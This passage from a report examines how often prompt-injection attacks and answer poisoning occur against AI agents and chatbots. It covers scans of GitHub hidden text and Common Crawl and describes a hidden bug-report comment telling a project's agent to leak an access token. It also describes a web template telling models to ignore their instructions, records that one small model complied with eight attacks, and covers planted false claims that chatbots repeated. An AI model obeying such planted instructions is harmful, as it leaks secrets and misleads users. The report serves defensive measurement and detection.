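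Searching for phrases produced many false alarms, mainly because people write about these attacks. Most of Google's initial matches were in harmless text such as research papers and security articles. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases, 116 of the 123 matches left after basic filtering were false. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 43% of their Common Crawl matches, but they automatically accepted every match in a page's HTTP headers, the information a server sends with the page. Without the header matches, the share falls to about 30%.

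Nakibly and Babo therefore searched GitHub for hidden text instead of particular wording. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. It contained a hidden comment with instructions for the project's agent to copy an access token somewhere it could leak from.

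Searching for hidden text is closer to anomaly monitoring, but such text was common. About 4.9 million items contained some, even after a filter had removed the markers left by review bots and similar automated tools. Two language models in turn narrowed these to 13,141. Of those, 7,890 contained only text from the projects' own templates, which GitHub copies into each new report, so reviewers checked the remaining 5,251 by hand. The second model had labelled 1,019 of these as attacks, but only 32 were. The reviewers found 11 more attacks among items with another label. Nobody reviewed the items that the models had discarded, so the full miss rate is unknown.

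Most of the 2,281 confirmed texts were harmless, and two-thirds were messages from projects to their own agents. Attacks made up about one in 3.3 million of the items scanned. At that rate, a detector that flagged one harmless item in 10,000 would raise about 330 false alarms for every attack, even if it caught every attack. Attacks are far more common in some other material. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found hidden instructions in about 1% of real résumés.

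On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks on GitHub were also still online and unchanged, and only one attacked project had removed the item. Some maintainers had closed the bug reports, but closing a report doesn't remove its text. Agents could still read the attacks, even if people had noticed them. Nakibly and Babo gave the 43 attacks to five models acting as the targeted agents. Four never complied, and the fifth, a small, fast model, complied with eight.

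Nakibly and Babo recommend that projects list the hidden markers they rely on and treat any other hidden text as an anomaly. They also advise checking who wrote the hidden text. Of the 43 attacks, 29 came from accounts with no link to the project. Many harmless bug reports also come from such accounts, so an alarm based only on the writer would be of little use on GitHub. Removing hidden text only when an outsider wrote it would combine the two signals and keep the projects' own messages intact.

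The web scan also found few clear attacks on site visitors. About 81% of the instructions Khodayari and colleagues found on Common Crawl came from the sites' own operators. The most common template in their full dataset was a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Some operators apparently wanted to keep AI systems away from their content.

All of these scans searched for instructions. They would have missed a web page that simply gives the wrong return period, because it contains no telltale phrase or hidden text. PoisonedRAG's false passages are of this kind, so the scans don't show how common such poisoning is.

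### False claims found in the answers

Some false claims were discovered because an AI system repeated them. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that coordinated posters got the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Spider's Web's *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje. Powód?* (2026), a Polish report from June, attributes the error to an internet joke. According to AdNews, such groups exploit the value AI developers place on first-person accounts on the discussion site Reddit. These posts come through the same channel as millions of genuine ones, so an alert for unusual sources would not catch them.

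Readers could easily tell that this answer was false because the president was alive. Most would not notice a wrong return period or a false claim about someone they had never heard of. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot-dog eating champion. The public knows this was poisoning because the journalist said he had planted the claim as a demonstration.

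A systematic audit can find errors that ordinary users would miss. Landymore describes an audit in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky shops, such as sites impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky shop, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. The scammers may have built these sites to deceive people rather than AI, so the figures measure bad answers, not deliberate poisoning of AI systems.

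The retailer could run a similar audit on its own assistant by asking it a fixed set of questions every day and comparing the answers with values staff have confirmed. This could reveal a false return period even if the page came from a trusted editor and looked normal to every filter. The audit would check only the answers to those questions, and staff would have to update the expected answers whenever a policy changed.
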